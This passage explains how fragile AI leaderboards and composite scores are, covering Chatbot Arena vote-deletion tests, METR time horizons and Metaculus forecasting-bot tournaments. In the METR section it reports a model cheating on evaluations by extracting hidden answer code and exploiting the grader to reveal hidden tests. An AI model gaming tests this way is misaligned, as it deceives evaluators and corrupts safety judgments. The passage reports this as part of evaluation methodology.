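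| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
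| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Lower places can depend on even fewer votes. One vote decided whether Gemini Pro or Mixtral 8x7B took the last place in Chatbot Arena's top ten, and three votes decided the last place in the top five. Changing the top three took 29 votes. A long list of models nearly always contains some near-ties, so it is not surprising when a cutoff such as tenth place falls between two nearly tied models.

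MT-bench was the most stable of the AI leaderboards. Its 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, compared answers to carefully prepared questions, whereas Chatbot Arena relies on anonymous visitors who ask their own questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and expert judges explain MT-bench's stability. Its leader's wider margin may also have contributed. In a September 2025 version of the analysis, which left out tied votes, the leader won 63% of its direct comparisons with the runner-up on MT-bench and 55% on Chatbot Arena.

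A further experiment on Chatbot Arena shows that a wider margin makes the leader harder to change. With every model included, Huang and colleagues had to remove only two votes to change the leader. After they took out all comparisons involving the runner-up, they had to remove 38, and after they took out the second- to fifth-placed models, 63. The voters and the kinds of questions were the same throughout, so the larger numbers came from the wider gap between the leader and its closest remaining rival.

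### The two decisive votes

GPT-4-0125-preview, an OpenAI model, lost both of the decisive comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Removing those losses moved it ahead of another version, GPT-4-1106-preview. The models that beat it were far down the ranking. StripedHyena-Nous-7B was 45th and Vicuna-13B was 43rd, though the paper's appendix puts Vicuna-13B 22nd. The rank of 43rd seems more likely, since Arena now lists the two models only 11 places apart, at 393rd and 404th.

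In the first comparison, a user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install. GPT-4 explained each step with examples. Vicuna gave a shorter outline that broke off before the end, and the user preferred it. In the second, a computer science student wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 suggested projects such as a compiler and a memory allocator. The student preferred StripedHyena's list of chatbots, recommendation systems and other ideas with little connection to C++.

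Huang and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers. It favored GPT-4's both times and rated the differences 4.5 and 5 on a scale where 5 means one answer is clearly better. GPT-4's answer always came first in the prompt, which could have helped it. Broderick told MIT News that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

Two odd votes do not justify correcting the ranking by hand, though. The Bradley-Terry model allows for upsets, so a strong model with a 95% chance of beating a weak one should still lose one comparison in 20. Other voters presumably made similar mistakes in GPT-4-0125-preview's favor, so deleting only its losses would bias the result. The fitting procedure also ignores the content of the answers, so any other loss to the same two models would have had the same influence. The test found two votes whose removal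 was enough to change the leader, but removing a different pair might also be enough.

How ties were counted may have mattered just as much. Without ties, GPT-4-0125-preview was already first, and it took removing nine of 39,716 votes to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead. Counting a tie as half a win for each side instead of as nothing was apparently enough to change which of the two led.

### The same models on Arena in 2026

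These votes are old, and the two leading models are versions dated November 6, 2023, and January 25, 2024. Arena's list of November 22, 2026, which is based on about 160 times as many votes as the study used, ranks them 283rd and 284th out of 427.

They are still next to each other. On Arena's list of four days earlier, both had a rating of 1,313 ±4, even though each had more votes (about 93,000 and 100,000) than the study's entire data set. According to the abstract of a 2026 conference talk on the research, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, more votes do not necessarily fix this kind of sensitivity. Here, the true difference seems to be close to zero.

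Arena has changed its ranking method since then. In a post about its ranking software, the company, then called LMArena, says it still uses the Bradley-Terry model but now adjusts the weights for models with fewer votes and calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of a bootstrap. Arena also shows a rank interval beside each model's position. It bases this interval on whether the models' confidence intervals overlap, not on a separate test of each pair.

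In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in those votes, which Arena now corrects for. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Biases like these can slightly affect thousands of votes, so removing a handful of influential votes would not reveal them.

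#### How many votes separate today's leaders

The leader on November 18 was four points ahead of the runner-up. The formula for a vote's influence gives a rough idea of how many votes that lead depends on:

1. The leader's margin of ±10 means a standard error of about 5.1 rating points, or 0.029 on the scale of *θ*.
2. Squaring this and multiplying by 0.5, for a win over an equally strong model, gives 0.00043, or about 0.075 rating points per vote.
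3. Dividing the four-point lead by 0.075 gives about 53 votes.

That is 1.2% of the leader's 4,273 votes but only 0.0006% of the 9.2 million votes on the whole leaderboard. The second figure looks alarmingly small mainly because most of those votes don't involve the leader. If Arena collected another million votes on models in the bottom half, that percentage would fall further, although the evidence about the top two would hardly change.

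This is a problem for a rule of thumb that Huang and colleagues cite in slides about the study. Under that rule, a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data reverses it. For votes, a percentage of only the comparisons that involve the two leading models would be more informative.

The issue does not arise on a benchmark where every system answers every question. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, the rule would accept the first-placed model's lead over the second (1.2% of the questions) and flag the third's lead over the fourth (0.1%) as doubtful, in line with the sign test.

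The treatment of ties matters less at the top of today's Arena than it did in the study's data. Leaving out ties removes about a quarter of the leading models' votes, but the top eight models are in the same order on Arena's lists with and without ties from the same date. A full deletion test would need the individual votes, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that the company releases only a fraction of them. Only Arena can therefore test the current ranking in full, though outsiders can test the released samples.

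### How much a worst case proves

Mistakes and missing votes do not normally all hurt the same model. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of random losses by removing a random 1% of each data set, 100 times. The leader stayed first every time on eight of the nine data sets, and 77% of the time on Chatbot Arena. When they removed only 0.1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, the leader stayed first 97% of the time.

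Removing 1% of the votes at random is a very mild test, so these results are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. It typically changes a score by about a tenth of its standard error (√(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.1). A leader could easily stay first in all 100 trials with a lead of only a quarter of a standard error, which is far too small to be statistically significant. Chatbot Arena's 77% implies a lead of about 0.07 standard errors. With a lead that small, an ordinary bootstrap of all the votes would have reversed the top two in nearly half of the resamples.

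So an ordinary confidence interval for the difference would also have shown that first place on Chatbot Arena was uncertain. The two-vote result shows this more vividly, but it does not reveal a separate flaw in the leaderboard, because a near-tie is easy to reverse in any dataset. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the basketball ranking, which suggests that the best teams had very similar records, not that the games were a poor way to compare them.

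Huang and colleagues reply that leaderboards remain fragile even when they allow for statistical uncertainty. They repeated the test with Arena's earlier ranking rule, which lets several models share first place if their bootstrap intervals overlap. The group in first place changed after they removed 29 votes on Chatbot Arena (0.05%), 25 on Search Arena (0.10%) and 125 on Vision Arena (0.42%).

In all three cases, another model joined the top group. This is a weaker result than a change of leader, because any rule with a cutoff can leave a model just outside it, and a small change in the data can then bring that model in. Still, the result shows that readers should not treat the edge of a top group as a firm boundary, even when the leaderboard's maker drew it with confidence intervals.

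A better defense of worst-case tests is that real data are not a random sample. Bootstrap intervals assume that the votes are independent draws from the population of interest, but one person may cast many votes, and the people who visit Arena may not resemble a company's customers. Broderick and colleagues make a similar argument about surveys, where some people refuse to answer and some answers get lost or garbled. The deletion test shows how much a ranking depends on a few votes without assuming random sampling, but it does not measure how likely the damaging change is.

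Worst cases are also more realistic when somebody is trying to cause one. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Random error is the wrong comparison for such an attack, because the attacker chooses votes for their effect. Min's team could raise a model's rank with votes on other models, whereas in the deletion tests on Chatbot Arena, every influential vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

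A leaderboard's maker can also use the list of influential votes to decide which votes to inspect. Besides the two upsets, Huang and colleagues examined five votes that decided fifth place in the version without ties. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had won all five against GPT-4-1106-preview, though the two models' answers were similar in content and style. In one case, both answers began by saying, in the same words, that a transformer model could be given custom embeddings. Votes like these may be close to random, and Huang and colleagues propose asking voters how confident they are so that the ranking could give uncertain votes less weight.

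### Fragile rankings that the test can miss

Any reversal the test reports is certain, because the last step refits the ranking. In all nine data sets, the refit confirmed the predicted change of leader. But if the test finds no reversal, the ranking may still be fragile.

The main reason is *masking*, in which several votes have a large effect together although none looks important alone. A method that scores votes one at a time can overlook such a group. Huang et al. (2025), in *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping*, found that many approximations of this kind miss real fragility even in ordinary linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models. A simple method passed their tests and could run many times faster than the others that passed. It removes the most influential data point, recalculates the influence of the rest, and repeats.

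The leaderboard study did not use the step-by-step method, since its aim was to show that small decisive groups exist. Its counts are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of votes that would change the leader. Fewer than 92 might be enough on MT-bench. The count for Chatbot Arena is two, and refitting the ranking 57,477 times, leaving out a different vote each time, would settle whether one is enough.

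## Composite scores that hang on a few tasks

Each vote on Arena counts once, but in an average over unlike tasks, one task can outweigh all the others together. Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into this problem with Atari video games, a standard test for learning programs for more than a decade. Every game keeps score in its own units, so researchers convert the points into a *human-normalized score*:

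(program's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points)

Random play scores 0 and average human play scores 1, with no upper limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared programs on 55 games. Two programs, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on James Bond, or 5,000% of human level. That game alone adds at least 0.91 to each of their mean scores, nearly as much as matching average human play on all 55 games.

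Many researchers therefore reported the median. But the median depends only on the one or two games in the middle when games are ranked by score, so a program can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it.

The median is also unstable when there are few runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known programs 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games on which a program gets only two to three hours of play. They then drew small sets of those runs and recomputed the medians, because most published results came from three or five runs. The program SPR led DrQ by 0.08, but SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100. DER was probably better than OTR, although the published medians ranked OTR higher. A reasonably precise median took 50 to 100 runs, too many for most research groups.

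### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* instead. The analyst pools the scores from every run of every game, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. In this invented example, three programs each play eight games once:

| Program | Scores, from lowest to highest | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
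| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 50 | 6.83 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 2.0, 5.0 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

Program A has the highest mean because of one game. Program C has the highest median despite scoring zero on three games, and Program B has the highest interquartile mean. If C had scored 0.9 on those three games, its median would still be 1.15, but its interquartile mean would rise to 1.13, above B's.

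The interquartile mean still ignores half of the results. If a program learns to play a game that all its rivals fail at, the new score may fall in the discarded top quarter and add almost nothing to the program's average. The interquartile mean also works better for graded scores than for items marked right or wrong. On this measure, a system that gets 70% of such items right scores 90%, and any system that gets at least 75% right scores 100%.

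Agarwal and colleagues used intervals and better averages to reexamine several published claims of progress. On the 55 Atari games, the intervals for M-IQN and an older program, Rainbow, overlapped heavily, although M-IQN's developers had claimed a better median. The order of the programs also changed with the choice of average. On the DeepMind Control Suite, where researchers typically report six simulated-robot tasks, most programs did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance that a run of one program beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC had supposedly overtaken PLR, but its chance of beating PLR was only 40% to 50%.

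Their bootstrap resamples the runs within each game but keeps the set of games fixed. The intervals therefore capture variance across seeds but not across games, so they cannot show how the programs would rank on other games.

Researchers still use the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests programs on modified Atari games, reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. It first averages scores across each game's modified versions so that games with more versions don't count more.

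### Fixed weights and hidden ones

Most composite scores of language models combine percentages, so no test can score above 100%. But tests with a wider spread of scores still have more influence on the ranking. If systems' scores range from 20 to 80 on one test and from 88 to 92 on another, the first test will decide most of the ranking even though both have the same weight.

For a composite with fixed weights *w*, A's lead over B is

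*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

where each *d* is now A's lead on a whole test. Suppose A leads by 10 points in coding and trails by 4 in science. If the composite contains only these two tests, A comes first whenever coding gets more than 29% of the weight. No amount of extra data can settle what the weight should be, since that depends on what the user needs.

Benchmarks with equal weights can also add different amounts of noise to a composite score. CritPt and HLE-Diamond have the same weight in the Artificial Analysis index, but CritPt's 40 questions can add up to 0.7 points of uncertainty to the total, while HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions add about 0.15. CritPt therefore contributes about 22 times as much variance.

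Models that tie on a composite score can also differ greatly on the work a particular user cares about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of six models on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of Epoch's composite index, which combines benchmarks using a statistical model rather than fixed weights. On Epoch's own tasks, graded by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

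### Changing the set of tasks

SuperGLUE, once a leading test of language understanding, averages scores on eight tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked 55 models on every possible selection of those tasks. The 70 ways to choose four tasks produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the 70 selections gave different lists of the top three or top five models.

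They call this *task selection bias* and argue that a method's reputation depends partly on which tasks a research community happens to adopt. Averaging also favors models that do fairly well on every task, since a model that does badly on one may be unable to make up the loss on the others.

The experiment probably exaggerates how uncertain the full SuperGLUE ranking was. A selection of four tasks is only half the test, and many of the 55 models were close variants of one design, so near-ties were likely. But the selections overlapped and all came from SuperGLUE, and tasks from outside it could have changed the order more.

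Agent benchmarks show similar instability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) ranked agents on random subsets of tasks and compared each ranking with the full-set ranking using *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlations were fairly high, but the lowest was 0.54 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, and −0.19 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. SciCode has only a few tasks of medium difficulty, so a random subset can easily miss the ones that separate the agents.

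The choice of tasks matters more when tasks rank systems differently. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) collected the results of 16 systems on 5,896 tasks from more than 50 benchmarks. The single score that best summarizes the results explained 67% of the variance between whole benchmarks but only 32% of the variance between individual tasks. A ranking based on a few well-chosen tasks had a correlation of 0.99 with the full ranking on WideSearch and 0.75 on CyberGym, which the paper attributes to the greater variety of CyberGym's tasks. These correlations are best cases, because the tasks were selected using the same results that their ranking was meant to reproduce. With only 16 systems, some tasks will match the full ranking by luck.

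A benchmark maker therefore has to trade variety against stability. Suppose a composite averages nine tests. If A's lead over B varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the average lead is 0.5 points. If the tests are more varied and the standard deviation is 6 points, the standard error is 2 points. The more varied composite covers more of what the systems can do, but replacing a few of its tests is more likely to change the leader. According to *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), earlier research found that modest changes to a set of tasks can change the winner when many models are compared.

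### Twelve languages

Multilingual tests can measure the effect of task choice alongside other sources of variation. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) gave four language models reading questions in 12 languages and sampled five answers to each. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. The table shows standard deviations, with the last two columns averaged over the languages.

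| Model | Between languages | Between redraws of the questions | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarus-7B | 8.92 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 11.03 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| aya-expanse-8B | 12.01 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| gemma2-9B | 5.05 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Language accounts for roughly 95% or more of the variance in each model's scores. Difficulty that the models share cancels out when they are compared, so this variance puts the ranking at risk only where the models have different strong and weak languages.

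Averaged over the 12 languages, the scores of Clarus-7B and gemma2-9B differ by only 0.3 points, but the model with the higher average leads by nearly 13 points in Spanish and trails by 9 in German. Removing any one of four languages (Spanish, English, Thai or Russian) would reverse their order. The standard error of the 0.3-point lead is about 0.5 if only these 12 languages are of interest, and about 2.0 if they are meant to represent other languages too.

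The type of average also affected the ranking. Sälevä and colleagues simulated new scores for the same languages 1,000 times. These two models finished in one order in 75.5% of the simulations with the ordinary mean, and in the opposite order in 94.9% with the geometric mean, which rewards even performance across languages. The best and worst of the four models kept their places throughout.

Large gaps also held up when fewer datasets were used. Sälevä and colleagues compared six models that pick out names of people, places and organizations, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. With all 61 datasets, 13 of the 15 differences between pairs of models were at least two standard errors. When they drew only ten datasets at a time, eight of the 15 were. All eight were between a version of the older model mBERT and a newer model, with average gaps of 6.6 to 12.2 points.

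### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead combines tasks into a *time horizon*, which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. A system with a two-hour horizon can complete tasks that take an expert two hours, though AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

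METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length.
2. The AI agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. A computer fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
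4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The curve has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time. The left side is zero at *p* = 0.5, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. With *t* in minutes, *α* = 5.7 and *β* = 0.6 give a horizon of about 12 hours. The same curve crosses 80% at about 2.4 hours.

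Related tasks, such as several versions of one programming job, form a family. The fit gives each task in a large family less weight, so 16 related tasks count about as much as four unrelated ones.

#### Why the longest tasks matter most

For a strong model, most of the tasks are too easy to help locate the 50% point. The next table uses the curve above to show how much information an attempt at a task of each length gives about the horizon, compared with an attempt at a 12-hour task. It assumes that the slope *β* is known, so the information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).

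| Human time | Predicted success | Relative information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98.9% | 0.04 |
| 1 hour | 89.6% | 0.37 |
| 8 hours | 58.7% | 0.97 |
| 12 hours | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 24 hours | 35.4% | 0.92 |

It takes about 23 four-minute tasks to match one 12-hour task. A short task has a large effect only if the model unexpectedly fails it, for the same reason that upsets have the most influence on Bradley-Terry ratings.

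Long tasks are scarce because people have to build them and then spend days doing them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Contractors had timed only five of those 31, and METR used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, lies near or beyond the end of the data, and estimating it depends on extending the curve. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

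#### Redrawing families, tasks and runs

METR calculates its intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It resamples the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task, and refits the curve to each resulting sample. The intervals therefore cover item variance as well as seed variance.

The intervals extend further upward than downward. Cotra, who works at METR, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is less than half of the estimate, while the upper end is more than five times as high. A redraw that includes few of the long tasks the model failed can make the estimated horizon much longer.

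More long tasks narrow the interval. The table shows how METR's estimates changed in January, in minutes:

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |

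GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new testing software. But the seven models for which it gave both estimates stayed in the same order.

The intervals of neighboring models overlap heavily, but here too, overlap does not mean the models are tied. A paired comparison would refit both models' curves on each redraw and record the ratio of their horizons.

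The measured rate of progress also depends on the tasks. From 2023 onward, the frontier horizon doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

#### Is human time the right scale?

METR's bootstrap treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so it doesn't change the ranking or the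 rate of growth.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems, replacing the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may also partly explain why GPT-4's estimate moved so much in January, because a small change in success rates can shift the crossing point a long way where difficulty hardly changes with length.

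Their new curves predicted held-out results better than the standard ones. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they recommend publishing them with plots of how difficulty varies with how long tasks take humans, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

#### A few disputed runs

Grading decisions on the long tasks can matter more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its submissions to exploit the grading system and reveal hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results of treating them differently. R&D World reports the results without the disputed runs.

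| Treatment of the disputed runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | |

Leaving out the disputed runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, shows how loosely the remaining tasks constrained the estimate of the model's limit. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Under the usual rule, Sol's horizon was almost the same as that of Opus 4.6, while under either alternative it was at least six times as long. Bootstrapping would not have revealed this effect of the grading rule, because each interval is calculated with the grading held fixed.

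An imprecise horizon estimate can still be useful for a safety decision if every value in its range would lead to the same decision. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor with respect to automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control. For Sol, a horizon of 11 hours might lead to a different decision than one of 270 hours.

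#### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks, and published the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no confidence interval. Part of any jump from earlier estimates may come from the change in tasks, as it did in January.

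The update also includes more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A work-week horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence that models can do a week of work that calls for judgment. A composite score that combined both kinds of task would depend heavily on how many of each METR included.

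## Live forecasting tournaments: the Metaculus results

Forecasting also calls for judgment, but forecasters' judgment can be compared once the outcomes are known. Metaculus has run tournaments for AI forecasting systems, or bots, since July 2024. In five of them, ten professional forecasters ("Pros", whom Metaculus picks for their track records) answered some of the same questions. The events had not yet happened, so no bot could have memorized the answers.

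Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the spring 2026 contest worked:

1. From January to April, a new question opened every two hours and stayed open to the bots for an hour and a half. In all, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions that counted.
2. Metaculus drew about 100 of these questions at random for the Pros, who had three days for each. The Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots could not see them.
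3. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros did not get, and made the top ten into a team.
4. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.
5. The two teams' forecasts on the 99 valid shared questions decided the contest.

Step 3 guards against the winner's curse, because the bots' luck in qualifying does not carry over to the shared questions.

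The *head-to-head score* is the peer score for a contest with only two participants:

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pro team's probability for it)

If the bots gave 60% to what happened and the Pros gave 75%, the score is −22. Negative scores favor the Pros.

### Spring 2026: more wins for the Pros, bigger wins for the bots

The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This means when the Pros gave a 50% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave about 49.4%. The interval includes zero, so either team could be the better forecaster.

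But the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of the 99. By the sign test, two equal teams would split the questions that unevenly only about 1% of the time. The average difference was near zero because the bots won by larger margins on average. For example, if the Pros won their 63 questions by an average of 10 points, the bots would have to win the other 36 by an average of 17.5 for the overall average to be zero.

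Counting wins is a poor measure of forecasting skill because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while a rival says 81%. The rival has an 80% chance of scoring better on the question, although the 80% forecast has the better expected score. The Pros' 64% win rate could therefore partly reflect bolder forecasts. The average score doesn't reward exaggeration, but it depends more on a few large differences.

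The bots trailed the Pros by only about 124 points in total. The interval implies that head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so removing three or four of the Pros' larger wins, at 36 points each, would have erased their lead. If the true gap is 1.25 points and the spread stays the same, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,650 questions, or about 17 more seasons of this size.

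The mix of question types also mattered. The bots averaged −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice ones, but +3.47 on numeric ones. The multiple-choice average is very uncertain because there were only nine such questions. The numeric average may be slightly too high, because Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range. This spares bots the penalty for their worst errors, although the site doesn't let people enter forecasts that bad either.

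### The earlier seasons

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season. The two 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions.

| Season | All questions | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |
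| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.5 |

In its report on Q2 2025, Metaculus warned against reading a trend into the first four seasons, in which the bots seem to fall further behind, because a constant true score of −15 would fit all four intervals. Multiple-choice questions also explain part of the drop in early 2025. Wilson and Bash, who analyzed Q1 2025 for Metaculus, report that the bots averaged −37.5 on these questions.

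The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to chance, because it was nearly 19 points, about four times its standard error. The gap also shrank relative to the spread of scores, from about half a standard deviation to less than a tenth. Easier questions could have narrowed the gap in points, because two teams that are both nearly certain of the right answer get almost the same score. But if easier questions had shrunk every difference by the same factor, the gap would have stayed the same relative to the spread.

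These intervals assume that the shared questions are independent. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that the organizers chose the Pros' questions for Q1 2025 by hand to avoid related outcomes. In Q2 2025 and spring 2026, they drew the questions at random and gave each one full weight, so a few related questions may have made those intervals too narrow.

### How well the bots' ranking held up

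The Spring 2026 results can also be used to test the bots' own ranking on fresh questions. Of the ten bots that did best on the bot-only questions, six were also among the ten best bots on the 99 questions shared with the Pros. If the ranking were pure luck, we would expect fewer than one. So the tournament separated strong bots from weak ones, but it could not establish exactly which ten were the strongest.

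The rankings changed more between seasons. Only three of the ten bots on the Q2 2025 team (pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot) made the spring 2026 team, and the Q2 2025 winner, Panshul42, did not. This is a weaker test, since stronger rivals joined and bot makers may update their systems at any time. Metaculus's own bots use nearly the same prompt every season, and the one built on OpenAI's o3 clearly led them in Q2 2025. In spring 2026 it came fourth of 65, behind bots that used newer models.

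### Ranking by the sum or by the average

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. In spring 2026, a bot called futuresearch answered only 51 questions. Its average would have put it in the top five, but its sum put it 41st. If its scores varied as much as the winner's, the margin of error on its average would be about 2.4 times as wide.

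The sum also favors bots that answer more questions. To match the winner's total with 51 questions, futuresearch would have needed to average 107 points per question, more than five times the winner's average. The next table shows how much the choice matters for six of the top bots.

| Bot | Questions | Sum | Place by sum | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 5,442 | 1 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
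| Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 5,293 | 2 | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| SynapseSeer | 296 | 4,993 | 3 | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
| manticAI | 293 | 4,690 | 4 | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 4,162 | 5 | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| CumulativeBot | 246 | 3,942 | 8 | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 |

If Preseen-Chestnut had kept its average score across all 297 questions, its total of about 5,422 would have put it second, 20 points behind the winner. A question that a bot doesn't forecast adds zero, the score of an average participant, so missing questions lowers a good bot's total but helps a bad one's.

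Ranking by sum rather than average also affects comparisons with people. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot on the 99 shared questions, ranked by sum. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered 71 of those questions, averaged 23.2 points, higher than the averages of six Pros. The interval around its average runs from 11 to 35, so this is weak evidence that it was better than any of them.

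Ranking by average has a different problem, because it rewards forecasters for avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even when they know the probability exactly. For example, a forecaster with an average score of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%. Sempere and Lawsen propose making everyone answer every question, or filling in the crowd's median forecast wherever someone skips.

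#### What one question can cost

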